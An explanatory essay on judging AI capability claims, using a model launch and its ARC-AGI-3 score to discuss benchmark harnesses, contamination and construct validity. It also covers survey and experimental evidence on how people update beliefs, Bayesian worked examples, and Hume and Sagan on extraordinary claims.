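# Doubting AI capability claims: how to weigh a single result against a trend of results

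## What a capability claim says, and what can be doubted in it

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a certain kind of task. Developers usually support such claims with test results, and they release most new models with a page of scores. A reader who doubts a claim has two kinds of evidence to weigh, the single result and the trend of earlier results, and these can justify quite different changes in the reader's belief.

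OpenAI made a much-discussed claim of this kind on 3 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a test on which every leading model had done very badly when the test came out earlier that year. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the player has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it, and people with no preparation have solved all of the games.

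OpenAI's executives went further than the launch post, saying that the release could mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the general abilities of a person, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked when future observers would date the creation of AGI and told reporters that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* pointed out that the launch materials make no such claim formally.

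Few of the replies disputed that the model was good. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that builds the test, called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and the real world does not. The foundation had warned when it launched the test that saturation would not prove AGI, which is compatible with co-founder François Chollet's statement, reported in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, also found the success impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but he asked how robust the ability was and expected trouble on open-ended tasks. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness,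 not the model* criticised the score itself, which depended heavily on the software that ran around the model. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, and Marcus answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

These people were doubting, or asserting, different things. Telling them apart takes a little vocabulary.

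### The terms of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens it to a standardized test. The article reports that in 1987 the best AI systems did no better than plain statistical methods on a speech benchmark from the Pentagon's research agency, which contributed to a long decline in interest and funding. Benchmarks matter even more now. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a field in which researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier score.

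The score depends on the scoring rule and need not be the share of tasks solved. ARC-AGI-3's rule divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the system takes, then squares the result. In The Decoder's example, a system that finishes a level in 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1% for that level.

A harness is the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. ARC Prize ran Astra in two of them. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra came close to a perfect score only with the Provider Adapter. People had already disputed which settings are fair in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*,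 Chollet ruled out any harness made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can switch on.

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. Hardt observes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that models now train on enormous copies of the web, so evaluators neither know nor control what a model has seen. OpenAI acknowledged this concern about ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. On a version OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months, Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of that drop may come from harder problems, so the figures do not isolate the effect of contamination. Astra scored higher than Sol on both versions.

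A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The standard example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. A saturated test can show that a system is at the top of the scale, but not how far above it the system might be.

### Four things to doubt

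Between a score and its significance stand four propositions:

- the number is correct;
- the number reflects the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure;
- the ability carries over to ordinary work;
- the consequences that people attach to the ability follow.

A person can accept any of these and doubt the next. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise asks evaluators to distinguish the claim from the evidence for it. It also asks them to check separately whether a test covers the relevant cases, whether its scores predict real-world outcomes, and whether something as abstract as reasoning breaks down into the parts the test measures.

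A reader may grant that OpenAI ran its tests in good faith and still doubt that a figure in the launch post is correct. The magazine Fortune compared archived copies of that post and found five altered figures, TNW reports. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% later that day, and then 4.2% again. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected that the company had rerun evaluations under different conditions until the numbers improved. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought it normal for scores to change in the last hours before a launch. Under either explanation, the published rate deserves a wide margin of error.

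Whether a correct number reflects the named ability is a separate question, which researchers call construct validity. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* (Bean, Kearns and Hafner) identifies it as a key area for improvement in AI testing. In ARC-AGI-3 tests with Duke University, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reports. Even if the 97.1% is accurate, it does not show an ability to learn new games, because the people who wrote the harness had supplied the strategy. The same doubt does not automatically apply to Astra, since OpenAI says the two settings it changed do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. TNW adds that any developer can use the features involved, although Live Science calls the harness inaccessible to rival developers.

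Marcus accepts that Astra does well at unfamiliar games but questions whether the skill carries over to ordinary work. Some evidence supports his doubt. Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower than its predecessor on a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. But in OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multistep business workflows, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%. How much this matters depends on what a person means by AGI. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a test of learning new games bears on that fairly directly. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted by Business Standard, describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a score on closed games is much weaker evidence for that.

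An ability that works outside the test may still not have the expected consequences. Expert assessors found that Astra, without its production safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run arbitrary code in well-defended browsers. Someone can accept this finding and still doubt that a wave of attacks is coming, because the version on sale refuses to write such exploits and OpenAI argues that the same skill helps defenders find and repair weaknesses. Whether the refusals hold up is a separate question. Cost can also limit an ability's effects. TNW reports that Astra cost about 75% more per task than its predecessor in Artificial Analysis's tests, so an employer who agrees that it can do a job may still leave the job to a cheaper model or a person.

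### One result, a set of results, a trend

One kind of evidence for a capability claim is a single result, which is one system's score on one benchmark in one harness. A single result is hard to interpret alone because 60% may be a strong score on one benchmark and a weak score on another, and readers can tell which only by comparing it with other scores.

A set of results covers one system on many benchmarks at about the same time, which gives some idea of the system's breadth. OpenAI's launch table, with some forty rows, is an example. Astra leads in most of the rows that include competitors, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, it scored 57.2% against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, it scored 61.2, hardly above its predecessor's 60.9 and below Fable 5.1's 65.7. A reader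 who had seen only the ARC-AGI-3 result would have expected a large lead almost everywhere. However, all the rows come from one developer on one day, and each score is the best across all effort settings, so a fault in that procedure would affect the whole table.

A trend is a series of scores by successive systems on the same benchmark. When GPT-5.6 came out, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the model's ARC-AGI-3 score was terrible by human standards but far above any earlier model's. He remarked that if the trend continued, the test would be saturated by the end of the year. OpenAI's September announcement came a few months earlier than that trend suggested, but it would have seemed sudden to a reader who remembered only that every model had failed the test at its release.

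However, a trend needs constant test conditions, and the comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's score in the Provider Adapter harness against Sol's in the Standard harness. TNW published that comparison and later corrected it. When both models are scored on the same harness, the rise is smaller but still enormous, and Astra has not saturated the test on the Standard harness. Scores from the test's two predecessors can't extend the trend further back, because the scoring rule changed.

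A misprint or a lucky run on one model will rarely recur across the next five, so a long trend is strong evidence that the numbers are roughly right. It does less to resolve Marcus's worry, because only evidence from open-ended work can show whether the ability extends beyond closed games, however much the scores on those games improve.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

Doubt comes in degrees, and probability theory has a way to keep track of them. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The credence a person holds before a given piece of evidence arrives is the prior, and the one they hold afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule links the two, and it takes its simplest form in odds. (A credence of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4.)

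posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. For a claim H and evidence E, P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), and the same equation holds for "not H". Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and gives the odds form.

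Suppose one person in 100 has a certain disease, and a test for it comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 9% of people who don't. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is then 90/9, or 10. Someone picked at random starts at odds of 1 to 99, and a positive result moves them to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Equivalently, among 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill test positive, and so do about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. If a patient's symptoms had already led the doctor to put the chance at one half, the same result would move the odds from even to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Both conclusions are correct, and they differ because the starting odds were different.

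A benchmark score works like the positive result once the claim is specified. If the claim is that Astra can learn closed, unfamiliar games efficiently, the likelihood ratio is large, because a system without that ability would seldom score as Astra did. The ratio is much closer to 1 for the claim that Astra can do most economically valuable work, since a system that is excellent at puzzles but unreliable at office work would produce the same score.

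Small doubts about the steps in a claim add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader is 95% sure that a reported number is correct; 85% sure that, if it is, it reflects the named ability; 70% sure that, if it does, the ability carries over to ordinary work; and 60% sure that, if all of this holds, the predicted consequences follow. The reader thinks each step is more likely than not, but their credence in the whole chain is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 34%. If an independent laboratory reran the test and got the same score, the 95% could rise to nearly 100%, which would raise the reader's credence in the whole chain to about 36%.

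## What the public believes AI can do, and how people revise such beliefs

Surveys in 2026 found many Americans wary of AI, but most of the questions were about trust, jobs or harm, and few were about whether AI can do specific tasks. Someone may fear for their job because they think AI is good at it, so the number of wary people is weak evidence of how many doubt claims about what AI can do.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, has the most direct questions about ability. The survey asked whether AI does certain tasks, from driving a car to giving medical advice, better than people, worse, or about as well. Americans still think AI does worse on every task included in both 2023 and 2026, but fewer think so than in 2023. The share who say AI does worse fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and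 five for medical advice, and the difference went to "about as well" rather than "better". Views on hiring recommendations hardly changed. Homework help was the only task on which the share rating AI better than people rose, from 26% to 29%.

Gallup's question about harm produced a different pattern. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Over those three years, Americans came to think slightly better of AI's abilities, while their view of its effects improved and then returned to about where it started. Treating the harm figures as a measure of doubt about ability would suggest that Americans became much less impressed by AI between 2025 and 2026, which their answers about tasks don't support.

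Other pollsters mostly asked about reliability, effects and institutions. Quinnipiac University (2026) released a poll in March. It reached 1,397 adults by phone, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February. The table sorts the main questions by what they measure.

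| Survey | Question, in brief | Answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Does AI do this task better or worse than people, or about as well? | Worse, on every task asked about in 2023 and 2026 | Belief about ability |
| Quinnipiac University | How much of the time can you trust information generated by AI? | 76% only some of the time or hardly ever | Belief about reliability, mixed with general trust |
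| The Decoder, on the Quinnipiac poll | Who should evaluate medical scans, even if AI is proven more accurate? | 81% AI and a doctor, 14% a doctor alone, 3% AI alone | Willingness to rely on AI whose ability is granted |
| Pew Research Center | How confident are you that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% not too confident or not at all | Distrust of companies |
| Pew Research Center | What impact will AI have on society over the next 20 years? | 40% negative, 16% positive | Expected effects |
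| Pew Research Center | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 63% too quickly | Attitude to the pace of change |

Quinnipiac's trust question is the hardest to classify. Someone who trusts AI's answers only some of the time may doubt its ability, or may have noticed that a capable system still makes things up. The share who trust it most or almost all of the time was 21%, about the same as the 22% Quinnipiac University (2025) found a year earlier, although the share who use AI for research rose from 37% to 51%. People can sensibly use a tool more without trusting it more if they check its output. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research also found mixed views in a later poll, conducted from 29 July to 10 August. Its senior research director said that Americans seem to recognise AI's potential to make complex information accessible but continue to question its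 accuracy (AP-NORC, 2026).

The question about medical scans separates ability from reliance more clearly, because respondents must assume that AI reads the scans more accurately than a doctor. The 81% who still want a doctor involved do not necessarily distrust AI, although a Quinnipiac professor interpreted the result that way. A doctor and an AI system may catch different mistakes and do better together than either does alone. Only the 14% who would rely on the doctor alone are clearly refusing to act on the ability they were told to assume.

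Some answers suggest that worried people rate AI's abilities highly. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly must also think it is advancing, and 51% of Quinnipiac's respondents said it was moving faster than they had expected. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults, or about three in five chatbot users, said that chatbots help their productivity, while 5% of adults said that chatbots hurt it.

Experts expect better things from AI than the public does. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, using surveys that Pew ran between August and October 2024. Among the experts, 84% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. For how people do their jobs, the figures were 73% and 23%. These too are opinions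 about AI's effects. The experts had written for or spoken at AI conferences, so they were probably both better informed about AI and more invested in it than the public.

A panel in which experts and members of the public forecast specific milestones provides better evidence of doubt about AI's abilities. Where the two groups' forecasts of capability differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. The AI Index is inconsistent about the experts' forecast for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. Its list of highlights gives 80%, but the chapter itself gives 18%. The public's forecast was 10%.

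### Asking the same people twice

Most repeated polls question new people each time, so they cannot show how individuals revise their beliefs. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), however, the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. In the spring sample, 42% expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 39% in the summer sample. Among the people who answered both times, the average change was 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. The same people moved 12.5 points towards opposing new data centres in their area, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers.

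The average stayed stable even though many people changed their answers, because the changes largely cancelled out. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Some of the changes were probably noise. The larger problem is that nobody knows how much four months of news about AI should have changed people's minds, so nobody can tell whether they revised too little. In an experiment, researchers can control how informative the evidence is and calculate how much people should revise their beliefs.

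### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, ran an online experiment of this kind with 500 people. A computer picked a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability. If 60% of the green deck were diamonds, 40% of the purple deck were. Participants saw the make-up of both decks and one card from the chosen deck, and gave the probability that the deck was green. Because the prior odds were even, the correct answer after seeing a diamond in this example is 60%. By varying the decks, the researchers tested 16 levels of informativeness, from cards that gave almost no information to cards that justified about 95% confidence. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of a bonus.

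People reacted too little when the card justified a credence of two thirds or more, which agrees with decades of earlier experiments. They reacted too much when it justified a credence below 60%, and treated the weakest cards as if they were about twice as informative as they were. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at around 64%, which corresponds to evidence about 1.8 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

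The researchers define the strength of a signal as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio (ignoring the sign) and fit the answers with a simple curve:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Because the exponent is below 1, perceived strength grows more slowly than true strength. On this curve, a card that should move someone from 50% to 52.5% moves them to about 53.8%, and one that should move them from 50% to 90% moves them only to about 83%.

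The proposed mechanism comes from the psychology of perception, where researchers have long used similar curves for judgements of weight and brightness. People form only an imprecise impression of how informative a signal is and compensate by leaning towards the strength they consider typical, so they overestimate weak signals and underestimate strong ones. Consistent with this account, participants whose answers varied more made larger errors in both directions, those who scored well on a short test of reflective thinking made smaller errors, and people improved with practice. A dislike of answering "50%" can't explain the overreaction, because 69 of the 72 people who saw a completely uninformative card gave exactly that answer.

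People also misjudged which evidence was worth buying. When Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards, most bought at least one that was too uninformative to be worth its price. When the cards were informative enough that participants should have bought three, 81% bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some purchases of uninformative cards, but not why people bought too few informative ones.

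Card games have low stakes, so the researchers also examined more than 20,000 sporting events on a betting market and options on the S&P 500 share index. They did not know how informative each piece of news was in these markets, so they relied on a property of Bayes' rule. If a person follows the rule, the squared changes in their credence will, on average, add up to the fall in their uncertainty, where uncertainty at credence p is p × (1 − p). For example, if someone at 25% learns the truth, their uncertainty falls from 0.1875 to zero. Their expected squared movement is also 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²). More movement than the fall in uncertainty indicates overreaction, and less indicates underreaction.

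News that arrives months before an option expires usually reveals much less about the final price than news in the last days. Option prices moved too much early on and too little, or about the right amount, near expiry. The betting markets showed the same broad pattern, with hockey as a partial exception. Prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs, so they are less direct evidence about beliefs than the card experiment. But they make it less likely that the card results arose only because bored volunteers were playing for small sums.

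### Strength and weight

*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2012), a chapter whose argument dates from 1992, distinguishes the strength of evidence from its weight. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) summarises strength as how extreme the evidence is and weight as how statistically reliable it is. People become over- or underconfident because they attend too much to strength and too little to weight.

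Suppose that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Getting 12 heads in 20 tosses is better evidence that the coin favours heads than getting three heads in three, even though the three heads look decisive and the 12 look like a mild tendency. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the likelihood ratio is about 5.1 for the 20 tosses and about 3.4 for the three. "Strength" here means only how extreme the result is, whereas in the card experiment it meant the full force of the evidence, which already takes the sample size into account.

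The card experiment provides some support for the idea. Participants gave three cards shown at once less weight than a single card that justified the same conclusion. The researchers point out that underrating the number of observations would produce this result. But everyone saw the three-card questions after the single-card ones, so participants may just have become more cautious.

A benchmark score has both strength and weight, in Griffin and Tversky's sense. GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 was extremely strong, but it came from one model in one harness. A modest improvement that recurs across many models, benchmarks and testing organisations is less striking but may carry much more weight. People who respond mainly to strength will remember Astra's result and hardly notice the modest improvement.

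### Watching an AI succeed and fail

The decks and markets did not involve AI, but Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied beliefs about an AI assistant in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 American adults work through ten questions on each of grammar, travel planning and pictures, in varying order. For each question, participants could answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

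To work out how far each person should have moved, the researchers needed to know how firmly that person held their initial belief. They therefore asked, before each task, what the person would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. Someone who expects to change their mind a lot after one answer has a weakly held belief, while someone who expects to change it very little behaves as if they had already seen many answers. Call the number of these imagined earlier answers n. After the t-th real answer, the Bayesian step is

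(outcome − current Bayesian estimate) / (n + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If a person starts at 60% and n is 9, a correct first answer should raise the estimate by (1 − 0.6)/10, or 4 points, and an incorrect one should lower it by 6 points.

The participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but on average by only 0.52 of the Bayesian step. Other ways of estimating n gave values between 0.47 and 0.49. Since n comes from people's own answers to the hypothetical questions, they revised about half as much as those answers implied they should.

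Beliefs also carried over from task to task. A person who finished one task with a 10-point higher opinion of the AI began the next with an opinion about 3 points higher. Some carry-over was reasonable, because participants thought they were dealing with one system, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. They didn't know that the AI's accuracy was scripted separately for each task. Biswas and colleagues treat the carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but the experiment does not show that 3 points in 10 was too much.

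In August 2026 the same team reanalysed the 7,200 individual responses in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) and found that 67.3% of them did not change from the previous estimate. Among those that did, the average change was 0.949 of what Bayes' rule requires. The earlier figure of about one half had therefore combined many responses that did not change with a smaller number that changed by roughly the right amount.

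This does not mean that people are good Bayesians whenever they update. Choosing only the cases in which a report moved leaves out small and missing changes, which raises the average, and Biswas and colleagues warn against reading the 0.949 as a measure of learning. An unchanged number also does not prove an unchanged belief, because people may round their answers, ignore small shifts or get tired of moving a slider. But rounding alone would probably not halve the average, since small unreported shifts should add up until the reported number jumps.

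The further an outcome was from what a person expected, the more likely they were to change their estimate of the AI's accuracy. But the people who never changed their estimate over all 30 questions saw outcomes that were, on average, just as surprising to them. Their estimates ended 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, no closer than at the start, while the others' error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

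### Judging AI as if it were a person

People's conclusions from a success also depend on which abilities they expect to go together. A person who can solve hard mathematics problems can nearly always count the letters in a word, and people may assume the same of a machine. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own.

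*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a related habit in a laboratory experiment. Participants predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would choose on behalf of a user in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. People therefore use humans as a template for AI's choices as well as its skills, although this experiment cannot show how anyone would react to a test score.

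If people do judge AI as they would judge a person, they will read too much into a single result, treating evidence about one ability as evidence about many. A reader who learns that Astra can master unfamiliar games may assume that it can also handle office work, because a person who learned so quickly probably could. A reader who sees it make a silly mistake may likewise conclude that it is generally incompetent.

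### Reactions to one headline and to a slow series

These findings suggest that whether people overreact or underreact to a single headline about AI depends on the claim they are judging. A game score is only weak evidence for the broad claim that AI can do most jobs, and the card experiment predicts that readers will make too much of it. The human template and the attraction of extreme results also push readers toward overreaction. The same score is strong evidence for the narrower claim that the system can learn such games, so readers who begin undecided should move toward believing that claim, but not far enough.

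For a slow series, the prediction depends on whether people react to each result separately or to the total. Ten independent results that would each justify moving from 50% to 55% on their own together justify a credence of about 88%. On the curve from the card experiment, a person who reacts to each result separately ends at about 93%, while a person who adds them up first ends at about 82%. Someone who follows every announcement may therefore become too confident, while someone who sees the same results on a single chart may remain too doubtful.

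The AI experiment points to a third possibility, that people do not visibly react to most results. If a small advance is roughly what they expected, they may not change their estimate, and a long series of small advances could leave them with an outdated opinion until something startling happens. This is compatible with the card experiment, in which people did react to weak cards. Each question in that experiment was a new problem that people had to answer, whereas participants in the AI experiment already had an estimate in front of them and could leave it unchanged. News readers are more like the second group, because nothing forces them to reconsider their view of AI each month.

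These studies are a limited guide to how people revise their beliefs about AI. Participants in the card experiment knew exactly how informative each card was, while someone reading about a benchmark has to guess how often an AI without the claimed ability would get such a score. The participants also had no stake in whether the deck was green, whereas people have jobs, investments and reputations that depend on whether AI is capable. Those interests could easily outweigh a misperception of a few points. The AI experiment gave immediate feedback and lasted for 30 questions, but a trend in AI takes years, and people forget much of it. In the betting and options markets, events settled every question on a known date, which seldom happens with a claim such as "AI can do office work".

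The prediction most likely to carry over to AI is that people's reactions will vary less than the quality of the evidence does. Participants distinguished too little between weak and strong cards even when the researchers had told them the exact proportions, and readers of a launch announcement have much less information. A direct test would ask the same people, before and after a major result, how well AI does a specific task. Gallup asks about tasks and Annenberg re-interviews the same people, but neither survey does both.

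## How much one result, and a run of results, should change a belief

Unlike the participants in the card experiment, a reader of an AI announcement has to estimate the likelihood ratio. An invented example, figures included, shows what such estimates imply.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model can do a small company's monthly bookkeeping without help, and reports a high score on a bookkeeping benchmark. A reader who has watched earlier models fail at bookkeeping gives the claim a prior probability of 5%. The reader estimates that the probability of such a report is 90% if the model has the ability, since even a capable model can have a bad run, and 15% if it doesn't. The second figure, the false-alarm rate, has to cover every way of getting an undeserved score, including contamination, a generous harness and plain error.

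likelihood ratio = 0.9 / 0.15 = 6

posterior odds = (1 / 19) × 6 = 6 / 19

Odds of 6 to 19 are a credence of 24%, so the reader should take the claim much more seriously than before but still think it is probably false. As with the medical test, the final credence depends on the initial one. A second reader who began at 30% would end at 72% after the same report.

### Why a higher score may not help

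With a false-alarm rate of 0.15, the likelihood ratio for a single report can't exceed 1/0.15, or about 6.7, even if a capable model is certain to produce the report. That maximum would raise the reader's belief from 5% to 26%, instead of 24%.

This holds however high the score is, as long as the false-alarm rate stays the same. A model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark may get 99% as easily as 90%, so the higher score is no evidence against memorisation. A higher score is stronger evidence only if a model without the ability would be less likely to get it. Small differences between models on a launch chart therefore matter less to a doubter than how the developer ran the test.

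Lowering the false-alarm rate has a much larger effect. If the reader could reduce it from 0.15 to 0.05, the same report would have a ratio of 18 and bring the credence to 49%. At 0.01, the ratio would be 90 and the credence 83%.

Suppose an outside laboratory tests the model on freshly written problems. The reader thinks a capable model would pass with probability 0.95, and a model without the ability with probability 0.10. A pass would be 9.5 times as likely from a capable model, so it would raise the odds from 6:19 to 3:1, a credence of 75%. A failure would be 18 times as likely from a model without the ability (0.90 against 0.05), so it would instead lower the credence from 24% to 1.7%, below its level before the original announcement.

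The reader may multiply the two ratios only if the figures for the retest account for the first report. The 0.10 has to be the probability that a model without the ability passes the retest, given that it passed the first test. A model that owed its first score to contamination will probably fail on fresh problems, but one that owed it to a generous harness may well pass again if the laboratory uses the same harness. If the reader thinks that whatever inflated the first score would inflate the second just as much, the retest adds very little evidence.

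### Hume on miracles

Philosophers have argued about this kind of calculation since the eighteenth century, mostly in connection with miracles. David Hume wrote in 1748 that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood "would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that this had happened or that the person was deceived or lying, and he would reject the greater miracle.

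The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* shows how to get a version of this maxim from Bayes' rule. If a miracle is very improbable, the probability that it did not happen is close to 1. If witnesses would almost certainly report a real miracle, the probability of the report given the miracle is also close to 1. These two terms roughly cancel, which leaves

posterior odds ≈ prior probability / false-alarm rate

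On this reading, a report raises the probability of a miracle above 50% only if the miracle was already more probable than a false report of one. The same shortcut works fairly well for the bookkeeping claim. Dividing the prior of 0.05 by the false-alarm rate of 0.15 gives odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%, close to the exact 24%.

The two parts of Hume's essay correspond roughly to the two terms in this fraction. In the first, he argues that the prior must be tiny, because a miracle violates a law of nature and uniform experience supports the law. In the second, he gives reasons to expect false reports: people enjoy tales of wonder, religious witnesses may lie for a good cause or out of vanity, and no miracle has had enough educated witnesses with a reputation to lose. Readers who discount a company's claims about its own product because the company gains from them are making the second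 kind of argument.

Both parts of Hume's argument have drawn objections. His contemporary Richard Price replied to the first that a miracle is "different from experience" rather than contrary to it. People have seen many dead men stay dead, but they did not observe the man who is said to have risen. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that if events unlike past experience were maximally improbable, people would have to be equally skeptical of every spectacular scientific discovery, which is absurd. These objections somewhat weaken the case for giving a new AI capability a prior of nearly zero because no earlier model had it. The earlier models' failures justify a low prior because the systems are similar, but nobody has yet seen the new model fail.

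George Campbell, another contemporary, objected to the second part. He argued that religious feeling can also make people resist a miracle story, particularly one that supports a rival religion. A report that persuades hostile witnesses is therefore stronger evidence. The AI equivalent would be a good result published by a competitor or a known critic, who would have had little reason to let a false one through.

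Campbell also thought the maxim trivial. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, goes further and calls the whole argument largely unoriginal, and mostly without merit where it is original. Peter Millican defends Hume by arguing that the maxim concerns the typical reliability of a kind of testimony, which would make it more than a truism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this interpretation raises a new problem, because even one person's reliability varies with the subject and the circumstances. For the same reason, a reader who knows how the developer tested the bookkeeping model should not rely on the average false-alarm rate of all AI announcements.

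The charge of triviality seems fair if Hume's maxim is only a rule for comparing two probabilities, because any believer in miracles can accept such a rule and dispute the numbers. William Vanderburgh denies that Hume was reasoning with numerical probabilities, and thinks Hume was only showing how much evidence a miracle would need.

### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

The saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is the best-known modern version of Hume's argument. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) credits the saying's popularity to a 1979 book by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who was writing mainly about paranormal claims such as levitation. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi had already asked for "extraordinary proof" in the 1970s, and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had made a similar point in the early nineteenth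 century.

Laplace gave the example of an urn with a million balls, one of them black. Suppose someone draws a ball, and a witness who is wrong once in 1,000 draws says it was black. The prior is one in a million and the likelihood ratio is about 1,000, so the probability that the ball was black is only about 0.1%. If half the balls in the urn had been black, the same witness would almost certainly have been right.

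In these terms, an extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. The saying is then correct but easy to misapply, because evidence can have a high ratio without looking spectacular. The bookkeeping model's near-perfect score could look extraordinary and still have a ratio below 6.7, while the outside laboratory's retest, a routine procedure, has a ratio of 9.5.

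Deming's main objection is that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", which lets people use the word for anything that is new or contradicts majority opinion. Deming would reserve it for claims that a huge number of observations directly contradict, such as the claim that a stone will float in the air when released. The claim that people could build a heavier-than-air flying machine was not extraordinary, even though people had seen many heavy objects fall, because stones don't have engines or wings. McMahon, in *Carl Sagan was wrong*, also questions whether people can use common sense to judge what is extraordinary, since modern science is so counterintuitive.

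Both objections are reasonable warnings against treating surprise as a measure of improbability. But Deming's definition is too strict to be of much use for AI. It counts earlier failures against a new claim only if they happened under exactly the same conditions, and every new model differs from the last in some respect. A reader who followed this rule could learn nothing about the bookkeeping model from a long record of similar models that failed at bookkeeping.

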